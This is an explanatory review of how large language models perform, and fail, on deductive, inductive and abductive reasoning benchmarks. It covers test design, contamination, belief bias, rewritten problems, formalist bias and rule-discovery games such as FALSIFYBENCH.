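# Deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning failures in large language models, and whether pattern matching explains them

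## What are deduction, induction and abduction, and how are models tested on them?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train first to predict the next piece of text and then to follow instructions. LLMs answer questions, write software and solve mathematical problems, but they also make reasoning errors, some of them on problems that look very simple. Logicians commonly sort reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction, and LLMs make errors in all three. Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true. Induction infers a general rule from particular cases, and abduction infers the hypothesis that would best explain an observation.

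A common explanation for LLMs' reasoning errors is pattern matching, in which the model answers by resemblance to cases seen in training and does not work the problem out. A more basic question is whether the errors show that LLMs lack an ability or that they have it but apply it unreliably. Answering that question requires a standard of good reasoning for each of deduction, induction and abduction, and tests that a model cannot pass without using the form of reasoning being tested.

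### Peirce's bag of beans

The division into deduction, induction and abduction comes from the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914). Until about 1865, logicians usually recognised two classes of argument, necessary and probable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*. Peirce split the probable class in two. In *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* (1878), he explained the split with three statements about a bag of beans: a rule ("All the beans from this bag are white"), a case ("These beans are from this bag") and a result ("These beans are white"). Any two can serve as premises for the third.

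| Form | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule and case | Result: these beans are white |
| Induction | Case and result | Rule: all the beans from this bag are white |
| Abduction | Rule and result | Case: these beans are from this bag |

Only in the deduction must the result be true if the rule and the case are true. The induction is wrong if there is a black bean at the bottom of the bag, and the abduction is wrong if the white beans came from somewhere else. But induction and abduction give conclusions that go beyond what the premises contain.

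In 1878 Peirce called abduction "hypothesis", and he later treated the three forms of reasoning as stages of scientific method. An investigator conjectures an explanation for something puzzling (abduction), works out what else would be true if the explanation were right (deduction), and then checks those predictions by experiment (induction).

The border between induction and abduction is less sharp than the bean example makes it seem. Someone who has seen many grey elephants, and none of any other colour, might conclude that all elephants are grey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) counts this as induction if the person relies only on the observed frequencies, and as abduction if they reason that a universal rule would best explain the observations. The conclusion is the same either way, so a test that records only conclusions cannot always tell the two apart.

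### What makes an inference good

Deductive arguments are judged by validity. An argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives a valid argument in which every statement is false: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. It is valid because true premises of that form would guarantee a true conclusion. An argument can also be invalid when its premises and conclusion are all true. The encyclopedia's example is that every pope lives at the Vatican and John Paul II lives at the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. An argument of the same form starts from the true premises that basketballs are round and the Earth is round, and concludes falsely that the Earth is a basketball. A reasoner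 who judges validity by whether the conclusion sounds true will misjudge both the toaster argument and the pope argument.

Induction has no such guarantee, so the standard is looser. A rule should fit every example, but fit is cheap: a list of the examples fits them perfectly and gives no help with the next one. The rule must also be general enough to cover new cases. In their survey of LLM reasoning, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Adaptivity*, turn this into a formula. Given examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), induction should return

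h* = arg min C(h), over all rules h with h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i,

where C(h) measures the complexity of the rule. In words, the best rule is the simplest one that gets every example right. Simplicity does the work of generality here, because a rule full of special exceptions costs more to state than one without them.

For abduction, Wu and colleagues require that the hypothesis, together with background knowledge, entails the observation, and that no rival hypothesis is more probable. Philosophers usually add other criteria for a good explanation, such as simplicity and agreement with well-established theories. If Tim and Harry ended their friendship after a row, and someone has just seen them jogging together, the natural conclusion is that they have made up. We may then learn that they are former business partners with financial matters still to settle. This new premise removes the support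 for the conclusion without showing any earlier premise to be false, which cannot happen with a valid deduction.

Another difficulty is that the best explanation anyone has thought of may still be a poor one, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot". Modern writers mostly use "abduction" to mean choosing the best explanation, but Peirce meant the earlier step of forming one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* points out. A multiple-choice test of explanations measures only how well an LLM chooses between them.

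### Language models and chains of thought

Given a text, an LLM assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The procedure has no explicit step for drawing conclusions from premises, so if an LLM reasons, it has to do so while computing the probabilities.

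A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Researchers first obtained such chains by putting worked solutions into the prompt, and later found that just telling the model to think step by step also raised accuracy on several kinds of task. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why writing out steps should help. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, but some problems need more steps as they get larger. A model that writes out a partial result can read it back and continue from there, so the total number of steps can grow with the problem. However, the written steps may not reflect the computation that produced the answer, even when they look sound.

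Instruction-tuned models answer directly, without long written reasoning. Reasoning models are further trained, usually by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards successful outputs), to write a long chain of thought before answering. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned and nine reasoning models, and let the reasoning models write much more text. A finding about one type may not hold for the other, and many older results on LLM logic come from models without reasoning training.

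### How a test is built

In a typical deduction test, by Islam and colleagues, a program writes a chain of rules, a starting fact and a question. A three-step problem reads: "If X₀ then X₁; if X₁ then X₂; if X₂ then X₃; X₀ holds; is X₃ true?" The model must reply "True", "False" or "Indeterminate". The right answer follows from how the program built the chain, so nobody has to mark the problem by hand. The chain length doubles repeatedly from 1 to 128 steps while everything else stays the same. There are twenty problems at each length, and every model gets the same ones. A separate set of problems has four-step chains and adds distractors, which are well-formed rules that have no bearing on the answer.

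Early versions of this design were flawed because the labels were A, B, C and so on, and their alphabetical order revealed the order of the steps. Islam and colleagues replaced them with random meaningless labels.

Invented words also keep a model from relying on its knowledge of the world. If a problem concerns cats and mammals, a model can answer from what it has learned about cats and ignore the premises. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of conclusions that new information can overturn, therefore uses pronounceable nonsense words generated from the letter statistics of real vocabulary, with any actual English words filtered out. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) invents only the categories, such as "wumpus", and uses real first names and ordinary properties. However, LLMs tend to do worse on unfamiliar material, so a low score on nonsense words may understate what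 a model can do with a familiar subject.

Induction and abduction are harder to mark, because many hypotheses fit the same observations. Sun and Saparov avoid this problem by starting from a complete fictional world, a tree of categories with members and properties. Their program hides some of the statements about this world and generates observations that the hidden statements would explain. The model then proposes hypotheses, and the hidden statements serve as the answer key. One score measures whether the hypotheses explain all the observations, and another measures whether they match the key exactly.

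A third score measures economy. To illustrate with real animals, suppose the answer key has three hypotheses, one of which is that all rodents are mammals, and each is used three times in explaining the observations, an average of 3. A model instead proposes five, including separate claims that rats are mammals and that squirrels are mammals. These five also explain every observation, so a score based only on fit would give both sets full marks. But the model's hypotheses are used ten times in total, an average of 2, so its economy score is 2 divided by 3, or 0.67.

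Researchers also use pairs of problems that differ in a single feature. They shuffle the answer options, reorder the premises or rename the characters, which doesn't change the logic. If accuracy falls, something other than the logic must have caused it. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) cites work by Gupta and colleagues in which reordering the options lowered accuracy on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, by up to 13%.

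### What a correct answer can hide

The right answer to every chain problem just described is "True", with or without distractors, so a program that always printed "True" would score 100% at every length. The models may not have done this, but a perfect score on these problems alone cannot rule it out.

Nwadike and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can answer correctly without reasoning. The first is memorization. For example, a model can recall that treating a lack of evidence as proof is called an "appeal to ignorance", a name that nobody could work out by thinking if they had never seen it. The second, which they call comprehension, is association between words. In one question from a common-sense test, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and a model can choose the correct option, "populated areas", just by linking "people" with "populated". They reserve "reasoning" for a search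 through intermediate steps whose number depends on the problem. They want researchers to examine the written steps as well as the answer, checking whether each step is valid and whether the steps are the ones that led to the answer. The second check is much harder, for the reason given above.

Contamination, the presence of test items in the training data, means that models may have memorized the answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several sources of contamination, including scraped copies of the test files, blog posts that work through the solutions, question-and-answer sets used in later training, and deliberate inclusion to raise leaderboard scores. Researchers can look for its effect by writing a new test of the same kind and comparing scores. Zhang and colleagues found that some models scored up to 8% higher on GSM8K, a public collection of school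 mathematics problems, than on a new equivalent called GSM1k, a result that *EsoLang-Bench* also cites.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, directly examined the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. They found at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in one of Olmo 3's training sets. The developers have since corrected the error. For two programming tests, Spiesberger and colleagues also found many training items with the same logical core as a test item but different wording. These are harder to detect, and no standard filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

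To measure how such items affect a score, they trained Olmo 3 on copies of half of ZebraLogic. Accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points on that half and by 6.5 points on the other half. In another experiment, they mixed disguised copies into the training data at four per 10,000 items, their estimate of the natural rate. Accuracy on unseen items of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, rose by 10 to 11 points. The MuSR result estimates how much contamination can raise a score, but it does not show that Olmo's published MuSR score was too high, because they found no MuSR copies in the data they searched.

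Freshly generated problems protect against word-for-word copies in the training data, but less well against familiarity with the type of problem. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three problems of a certain kind with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to work through the next problem, while the second may solve it out of habit.

### Missing or unreliable?

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), counts a response as a reasoning failure if it departs markedly from logical coherence, relevance or fact. It divides failures into three types. Fundamental failures come from the way LLMs are built or trained and appear across many tasks. One example is the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often cannot supply "B is A". Application-specific failures belong to a particular domain, such as physics problems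 or judging what another person believes. Robustness failures occur when performance looks adequate but shifts after a change that should make no difference, such as reordering the premises.

The division is closely related to the question of whether an ability is missing or unreliable, but it does not settle it. Song and colleagues describe some failures, including human-like biases, as fundamental in origin and as robustness problems in their effects. Comparing results across many versions of one problem can help. A model that lacks an ability should do no better than chance on any version that offers no shortcut, while a model with an unreliable ability should clearly beat chance on some of those versions and fail on others with the same logic. With three possible answers, chance is one in three, so a few successes prove little. The comparison also works only if the successful versions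 are not simply the ones that most resemble the training data.

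## How well do language models deduce?

Even small LLMs do very well at the simplest kind of deduction. Islam and colleagues tested this with chain problems, in which a model follows "if X then Y" rules for up to 128 steps. All sixteen models they tested were open-weight (anyone can download them), and each ran on a single consumer graphics card.

### Long chains and irrelevant rules

The seven instruction-tuned models all scored 100% on the 128-step chains, and seven of the nine reasoning models scored at least 95%. The other two, both small models related to DeepSeek-R1, did worse, with deepseek-r1:14b scoring 85% and deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b scoring 70%. There were only twenty problems at each length, so one wrong answer lowered a model's score by five percentage points, and 95% is not clearly worse than 100%.

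Distractors, or irrelevant rules, lowered scores slightly more. With a four-step chain and up to 128 distractors, nine of the sixteen models never fell below 95%. Five fell below 95% only at 128 distractors, where the lowest score was 80%. Llama 3.1 8B dropped to 90% at 32 distractors, and deepseek-r1:14b to 65% at 64. Reasoning training gave no consistent advantage, since 128 distractors lowered the scores of some reasoning models but not those of some instruction-tuned models.

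However, a model could get full marks on these problems by always answering "True", and there are two reasons to suspect that some models did not work through the chains. Islam and colleagues limited the instruction-tuned models to 128 tokens per reply, too few to write out a 128-step chain before answering. The same models usually answered "True" when the premises contradicted each other.

### Deeper proofs

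A better test mixes conclusions that follow from the premises with conclusions that do not. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) introduces such a test, PROLONG. The model must decide whether a given statement can be proved from a short program of facts and rules, written in the programming language Prolog. The rule "p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X), s(X)", for example, means that p holds between X and Y if q holds between Y and X and s holds of X. The natural method is to work backwards, finding a rule that would establish the statement and then trying to prove each of that rule's conditions. The depth of a problem is the number of rules on the longest path from the statement down to the facts.

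Each program comes with one provable statement and one unprovable statement, which Al-Negheimish and colleagues made by altering a single fact. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. All eight reasoning models they tested were nearly perfect on shallow problems, but most scored close to 50% beyond depth 10. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did well up to depth 12 and then fell sharply. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the best of the eight, but its score dropped to 67% at depth 20. Stronger models have come out since, so the depth at which the best ones fail has probably changed.

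Ten levels of Prolog are harder than a chain of 128 rules because a PROLONG rule often has two or more conditions, and each condition needs its own proof. The problem branches as it gets deeper, and its median length grows from 133 tokens at depth 0 to 62,000 at depth 22. A provable statement depends on every fact in the program, so the model can't skip any of them.

This leaves open whether the models fail because the proof is deep or because the text is long. To find out, Al-Negheimish and colleagues wrote a second set of problems in which the text stayed the same length at every depth. They ran both sets on four open-weight models, with these average scores:

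| Depth | Text grows with depth | Text fixed at about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

Greater depth and greater length each reduce accuracy. At depth 0, where the model only has to look up a fact, accuracy was almost 14 points lower when that fact was in a long program. With length held fixed, accuracy fell by 17 points between depth 0 and depth 10.

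Most errors were provable statements that the models said could not be proved, an answer they gave more often as problems got deeper. At depth 22, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements. Many of the right answers at this depth were lucky. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly rejected 91 of the unprovable statements, but only 11% of its explanations for these named the missing fact. GPT-5.5 did better, naming the missing fact in 34 of its 84 correct rejections, though some of its replies gave no explanation.

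These results suggest that the models can deduce, but unreliably. Models that solve nearly every problem at depth 4 can evidently apply a Prolog rule, and deeper problems only require more steps of the same kind. The models lack a procedure that stays reliable over many steps. An ordinary Prolog interpreter has one, and it solves the largest of these problems in half a second. Part of the shortfall may come from the output limit, which was 64,000 tokens for most models. Two of the Qwen models ran out of tokens even at depth 10, and Al-Negheimish and colleagues accept that a higher limit might raise the scores.

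### Believable conclusions

PROLONG uses meaningless symbols, so a model cannot draw on what it knows about the world. Problems in ordinary language let it use that knowledge, which causes a different kind of error. A content effect is a change in accuracy caused by changing what a problem is about while keeping its logical form the same. The best-known example is belief bias, the tendency to accept or reject an argument based on whether its conclusion is believable.

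Researchers usually test for belief bias with syllogisms, which are arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises about categories. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid but has a true conclusion, like the pope argument. "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk" is valid but has a false conclusion, like the toaster argument.

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared models and people on three tasks and found content effects in both. Content made little difference on the easiest task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. On syllogisms, both groups were less accurate and did better when the content supported the logic. The hardest was the Wason selection task, where participants choose which cards to turn over to check an "if–then" rule. The models were generally more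 accurate than the people on it, but the content also affected them more. According to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), Bertolazzi and colleagues later found that models choosing between several conclusions preferred the plausible ones whether or not they followed, and Balappanawar and colleagues found content effects in a range of other inference rules.

Results for more recent models are mixed. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested fourteen models on 160 syllogisms, including versions with invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons". It measured belief bias as accuracy where logic and belief agree, minus accuracy where they conflict. The average gap was 10.8 percentage points. Four models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had gaps of less than 2 points.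 A small model, Llama 3.2 3B, had the largest gap, scoring 82.0% where logic and belief agreed and 35.2% where they conflicted.

The large gaps probably overstate belief bias. Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, which made the mix of valid and invalid syllogisms uneven. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 syllogisms in which logic and belief agree are invalid, while 58 of the 78 in which they conflict are valid. A model that called every argument invalid would therefore score 78% where they agree and 26% where they conflict, a 52-point gap unrelated to belief. Llama 3.2 3B behaved much like this, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments. Gemma 3 27B tended to accept too many arguments, and its gap was reversed, at −13.7 points. The small gaps of the best models are more trustworthy, because a model that gets 99% of the problems right can't be showing much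 bias of any kind.

A competition in 2026 used a more careful measure. SemEval-2026 Task 11, in which research teams worked on the same set of syllogisms, sorted the arguments into four groups by validity and plausibility. As *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) explains, the organisers averaged two differences in accuracy, one between valid and invalid arguments and one between plausible and implausible arguments, balancing each for the other feature. The plausibility difference is the one that isolates belief, since a model that always answered "invalid" would show no difference there. The average of the two is the content effect (CE), and it lowers a team's score:

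score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)).

A system with no content effect keeps its full accuracy as its score, because ln 1 = 0. Any content effect makes the denominator larger than 1, so an accurate system can score lower than a less accurate one whose errors depend less on content.

### Rewritten problems

Wording can also cause errors when belief plays no part. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with "logical obfuscation", which means rewriting a problem in a more complicated way while keeping its logic and answer. Its 1,108 questions cover first-order logic (a formal language for statements with "all", "some" and "not"), family relationships, number series and directions. In one original question, a traveller walks 5 km north and 3 km east, and the task is to find his final position. In the rewritten version, he walks 6 km north, 4 km east,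 6 km south, 3 km east, 4 km west and 5 km north. The detours cancel out, so the answer is the same.

Borah and colleagues report that six models lost an average of 28.8% of their original scores. GPT-5, for example, fell from 98% to 56% on the logic questions, a drop of 42 points, or 43% of its original score. However, the 28.8% average seems to cover only four of the models (GPT-5, o4-mini, QwQ-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro raises it to about 34.5%.

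The rewritten questions probably did not all keep their original logic. Borah and colleagues print four of GPT-5's errors, and in three of them GPT-5's answer fits the rewritten text. One original question states that any game selling more than a million copies will be in a Top 10 list, and that *The Legend of Zelda* sold more than a million. It follows that *Zelda* is on the list. In the rewritten version, a game must sell more than a million copies to be on the list, but selling that many no longer guarantees it a place. GPT-5 pointed this out and answered that the conclusion did not follow, but this was scored as wrong because it did not match the answer key.

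The other two cases are similar. A family puzzle about "the only son of my grandfather" became one about the only son of "my great-grandfather's only grandson", which moves everything down a generation. A puzzle about two people who set off in opposite directions lost the words "in opposite directions". The fourth case was a real error: GPT-5 worked out that the missing number in a series was 31 but answered 141, the number that would come after the end of the series.

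Four examples can't show how common such faults are, and Borah and colleagues had two people check the questions. But the scores on the logic questions also fit the suspicion that the questions are faulty. GPT-5 scored highest on the original version and dropped the most on the rewritten one, while two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, scored exactly the same on both. One would expect this if careful reading counted against a model. The direction puzzles are better evidence of a real weakness, because it is easy to check that the detours cancel out. GPT-5's score on these fell from 64% to 44% when it answered without worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step. But the rewritten puzzles take more steps to solve, which may explain some of the drop.

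Borah and colleagues also argue that obfuscation makes models rely more on memorization. They applied a statistical test for memorized text to Llama 3.1 8B, and it gave higher readings for the rewritten questions than for the originals. The originals came from public websites and an older test, but the rewritten versions did not exist when Llama 3.1 8B was trained, so it could not have memorized them. Something else in the rewritten questions must have raised the readings, perhaps their stilted and repetitive style.

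### Textbook logic and everyday judgement

So far an error has meant a departure from logic, but following logic sometimes gives an answer that most people would find odd. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tests such cases with 200 problems, twenty for each of ten patterns of inference. The researchers labelled each pattern by whether it is valid in standard formal logic and by whether people would accept it in everyday life. They then asked four reasoning models, and three non-reasoning models told to write a chain of thought, whether the conclusion followed. The percentages below show how often the models' answers matched everyday judgement.

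| Formal logic | Everyday judgement | Example | Reasoning models | Non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Accept | It is raining, and if it rains the ground is wet, so the ground is wet | 100% | 99.2–100% |
| Valid | Reject | You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie | 2.5–22.5% | 25–66.7% |
| Invalid | Accept | You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake | 12.1–40% | 47.9–92.9% |
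| Invalid | Reject | It is raining, so it is raining and cold | 100% | 80.8–100% |

The reasoning models made no errors on problems where logic and everyday judgement agree. Where the two diverge, these models mostly followed logic, a tendency Ozeki and colleagues call formalist bias. They measure it on the diverging problems only, as the share of answers that follow logic minus the share that follow everyday judgement, so scores can range from −1 to +1. The reasoning models scored between +0.36 and +0.75, and the non-reasoning models scored below zero.

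Logic and everyday judgement differ most sharply on a pattern called "vacuous truth". An example is the argument that 2 + 2 is not 5, so if 2 + 2 is 5, then there is a blue car outside. Most people would reject this, because arithmetic has nothing to do with cars. But in textbook logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Here the premise rules out A, "2 + 2 is 5", so the conclusion is true whether or not B is true, and the argument is valid. The reasoning models almost always accepted such arguments, matching everyday judgement on just 1.3% of these problems.

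This is not a failure of deduction. The question was whether one statement "follows from" another, and the models gave the answer taught in any introductory logic course. But the everyday answer is also defensible, and the question did not specify which standard to use. Some philosophers argue that "if" in ordinary English means something different from "not A, or B", and relevance logicians have built formal systems that require a connection between premise and conclusion. It is also unclear how many people would agree with the everyday labels, because Ozeki and colleagues took them from the literature in logic and linguistics and have not yet compared them with people's judgements on a large scale.

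The error in the cake example is harder to excuse. Someone who is told "you may have cake or fruit" may take the cake, and a model that denies this gets the speaker's meaning wrong. The inference is not valid in standard logic, but this is a known shortcoming of standard logic as an account of permission, and linguists have proposed several ways to fix it.

Ozeki and colleagues also varied the instructions. When they asked for strict formal logic, all four reasoning models scored at least +0.86. Two of the three non-reasoning models reached +0.84 and +0.95, so they could also apply textbook logic when asked. Asking for everyday interpretation worked less well. Two of the reasoning models moved to about −0.5, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b stayed near zero and still followed logic in about half of the diverging cases. If the labels are right, those logical answers do count as failures,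 because the instruction specified which standard to use.

### Which tests still separate the models

Several deduction benchmarks are now too easy for good models. On the syllogisms used by Poddar and colleagues, six of the fourteen models scored above 95% in 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 99.6%. Two older synthetic benchmarks, ProofWriter and ProntoQA, stop at five steps of reasoning. The four open-weight models in the PROLONG experiment averaged 97.8% at depth 4, which suggests that five-step problems no longer reveal much about such models. Borah and colleagues add that ProofWriter, ProntoQA and LogicBench, a test of many inference types, generally use clean and direct wording. ProofWriter does, however, supply full proofs, according to *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026), so researchers can check a model's intermediate steps as well as its answer.

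FOLIO is a standard test in which a model reads short stories and judges whether conclusions about them are true, false or unknown. Experts wrote the questions and translated each sentence into first-order logic. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked the validation set by hand and found mistakes in 42.5% of the logical translations and 8.4% of the answer labels. A model that reasoned perfectly would therefore score only about 92% against the original labels, and a model could score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers.

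The faulty translations matter for a related task, in which a model translates English into logic and a solver does the deduction. A solver is a program that decides by exact rules whether a set of formal statements can all be true together. When Brunello and colleagues corrected FOLIO's translations, the score of Google's Gemma 4 31B on this task rose from 50.9% to 74.2%. Nearly half of the model's apparent errors had therefore come from mistakes in FOLIO's translations.

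Researchers have responded with harder tests. *FOL-Proof* (2026) introduced 2,000 English sentences paired with logical formulas, each with seven to ten properties or relations, partly because of concern that the classic benchmarks would be too easy. But new tests can quickly become too easy as well. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) used cases from a tabletop detective game and compared models with computer science undergraduates. Over nine months of 2025, the expected performance of AI models rose from the bottom quarter of the students to the top 14%, and the study predicted that the best models would saturate the test by the end of 2026. Longer case files still lowered the models' scores, much as longer programs did in PROLONG. When all the evidence was available, the models were no better or worse at deduction, relative to the students, than at induction or abduction.

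## How well do language models infer a rule from examples?

A typical induction test gives a model examples that follow a hidden rule, then a question about a new case. The model has to infer the rule and then apply it, and applying a rule is deduction. A wrong answer can come from either step, so weak deduction can make a model's induction look worse than it is.

### Separating the rule from its use

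In *Inductive or Deductive?* (2024), Cheng, Yang and colleagues at UCLA and Amazon tried to measure inferring a rule separately from applying it. They used addition in unfamiliar number bases. In base 8, for example, 76 + 76 = 174, because digits carry at eight instead of ten. In the deductive version, they told the model the base and asked for the sum. In the inductive version, they gave it eight solved sums without naming the base and asked for a short Python program that adds in the same way. A Python interpreter then ran the program on new sums, so the model never had to apply the rule itself.

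| Base | GPT-4, told the base | GPT-4, inferring the base | Claude 3 Sonnet, told the base | Claude 3 Sonnet, inferring the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.0% | 100% | 71.0% | 0% |
| 9 | 69.7% | 100% | 18.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 11 | 55.1% | 100% | 33.4% | 9.5% |
| 16 | 81.9% | 100% | 86.8% | 100% |

GPT-4's programs also made no errors on tasks with changed word orders, altered compass directions and three ciphers. Cheng and colleagues concluded that LLMs are remarkably good at induction and that deduction is the greater challenge. But in bases 8, 9 and 11, Claude 3 Sonnet was better at adding when told the base than at inferring the base. GPT-3.5 also failed to find several of the rules.

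The tasks made induction fairly easy. The prompt identified the examples as sums in an unknown base, so the model only had to work out the base. Cheng and colleagues accept that the task would be overwhelmingly complex without this restriction, because countless other rules would fit the examples.

Some of the deductive tests were also unfair. In one, the model had to give the coordinates of furniture in a room, and GPT-4 scored only 11.9% even with ordinary compass directions. The prompt described a chair as being to the east, but didn't specify that this meant the middle of the east wall. With worked examples that made this convention clear, GPT-4 scored 100%.

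Cheng and colleagues found better evidence of weak deduction in a smaller experiment, where they gave GPT-3.5 working programs and asked it to carry them out. The Python interpreter got every sum right when it ran the same programs, but GPT-3.5 got 39.8% right in base 8 and 15.2% in base 11. So some LLMs of that period could not reliably follow a rule even when they had it in full. The claim that LLMs induce well is based mainly on GPT-4 and on familiar kinds of rules.

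### Guesses that are too narrow

Cheng and colleagues chose the examples for the model, but scientists usually have to decide what to test. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason studied how people do this. He told participants that 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule. They could propose other triples, and the experimenter said whether each one fit. The rule was "any increasing sequence of three numbers", but many participants settled on a narrower rule, such as "even numbers increasing by two".

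Someone with that guess might test 8, 10, 12 and learn that it fits the rule. Every triple that fits the guess also fits the true rule, so tests of this kind always get a "yes". Refuting the guess takes a triple that breaks it but fits the rule, such as 1, 2, 3. The triple 6, 4, 2 breaks both, so the "no" it gets doesn't refute the guess.

Psychologists call an example that fits the current guess a positive test, and one that does not fit it a negative test. Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987 that the value of positive testing, which had a poor reputation because of Wason's result, depends on how the guess relates to the rule. If the guess is too broad, only a positive test can refute it.

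*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) turns Wason's task into a word game for LLMs. The hidden rule is a broad category, such as "animal", and the three starting items come from a narrower one, such as "vertebrate", so the model's first hypothesis tends to be too narrow. On each turn, the model either states its current hypothesis and tests three new items, or guesses the rule. A wrong guess uses up a turn but does not end the game. Twelve models each played the same 100 games of up to 20 turns.

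OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat did best, finding the rule in 75% of games. The best instruction-tuned model, DeepSeek-V3.1, found it in 41%, and the other instruction-tuned models in 33–35%. Despite their reasoning training, the smallest models did worse than the instruction-tuned ones. GPT-5-Nano found the rule in only 12% of games and Qwen3.5-9B in 21%.

Models that made more positive tests tended to win fewer games. Across the twelve models, the Spearman rank correlation between the two was −0.779, where −1 would mean that one ranking is exactly the reverse of the other. Positive tests made up 27.3% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66–82% for the instruction-tuned models.

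This doesn't prove that negative testing caused the wins, since a stronger model might both test more cleverly and win for other reasons. Comparing games played by the same model avoids that problem, and 20% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive in the games it won, compared with 50% in those it lost. However, the games differed in difficulty. When the rule was "artifact", meaning a man-made object, models made more positive tests than in other games and most models won no more than 30% of the time, perhaps because artifacts have so little in common. A better reason to believe that negative testing helps models win is that a player whose guess is too narrow learns nothing from positive tests.

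The model that played also gave the feedback, through a separate call that had access to the rule. Bertolazzi and colleagues had a person check a sample of this feedback. Most models' feedback was correct 85–95% of the time, and the errors had no clear effect on which models won.

### One game won and one lost

In a game that GPT-5.2-Chat won, the hidden rule was "body part". The starting items were a thermoreceptor, a lateral line (an organ fish use to sense movement in water) and a third eye, all sense organs. On turn 1 the model guessed that the rule was about specialised sensory organs and tested three more, including an electroreceptor. All three fit the hidden rule, as any sense organ would have.

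On turn 2 the model tested a retina, a cochlea and a neuron, choosing the neuron because it is a nerve cell and not a sense organ. The three items did not all fit. This was a negative test, but like 6, 4, 2 in Wason's task, it did not rule out the narrow guess, because a neuron did not count as a body part either. On turn 3 the model included a taste bud to test whether the rule covered only unusual senses. All three items fit, so it widened its guess to "sensory organs or sensory receptors" and submitted that on turn 4, but the guess was wrong.

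On turn 5 the model tested organs of sight, hearing and smell, which added little to the evidence from turn 3. On turn 6 it tested a heart, a kidney and a lung. All three fit the rule although none is a sense organ, which refuted the narrow guess. On turn 7 the model answered "anatomical body parts" and won.

GPT-5.2-Chat lost another game even though it made plenty of negative tests. The rule was "artifact", and the starting items were a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid. By turn 12, its tests had shown that gears, chairs, cars and computers fit the rule, while rocks, trees and rivers did not. "Man-made objects" would have explained every answer so far, but the model never guessed it. Its guesses included "man-made components of engineered systems", "non-living things" and "countable nouns", and it ran out of turns.

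It also tried rules about spelling. On turn 13 it guessed that the words all contained the letter "o", though neither "chair" nor "car" does. GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one rule about the words rather than the things they name in 92% of the games it lost. So a model has to do more than refute bad guesses, because it can have all the evidence it needs and still fail to propose the right rule.

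### Acting on an inferred rule

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use a rule once they have inferred it. Their benchmark, HERO'S JOURNEY, is a text adventure in which the player must defeat a guardian. The player has to work out from records of earlier adventures how the guardian's class and role determine what is needed. In one task, the class sets the size of the weapon and the role sets its colour. If rangers require a colossal weapon and berserkers a grey one, a ranger-berserker requires a colossal grey one. The player then has to go to the armoury, buy the weapon, go to the guardian and attack.

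In four of the eight tasks, the hidden rule determines the weapon, and in the other four it determines an extra step, such as performing a ritual before buying the weapon. The records always contain enough information to identify the rule, though they are mixed with four others that follow no pattern.

A player can also win by trying every option, so the score rewards speed. It multiplies the success rate by the average efficiency of the successful attempts, where

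efficiency = (n/t − 1) / (n − 1).

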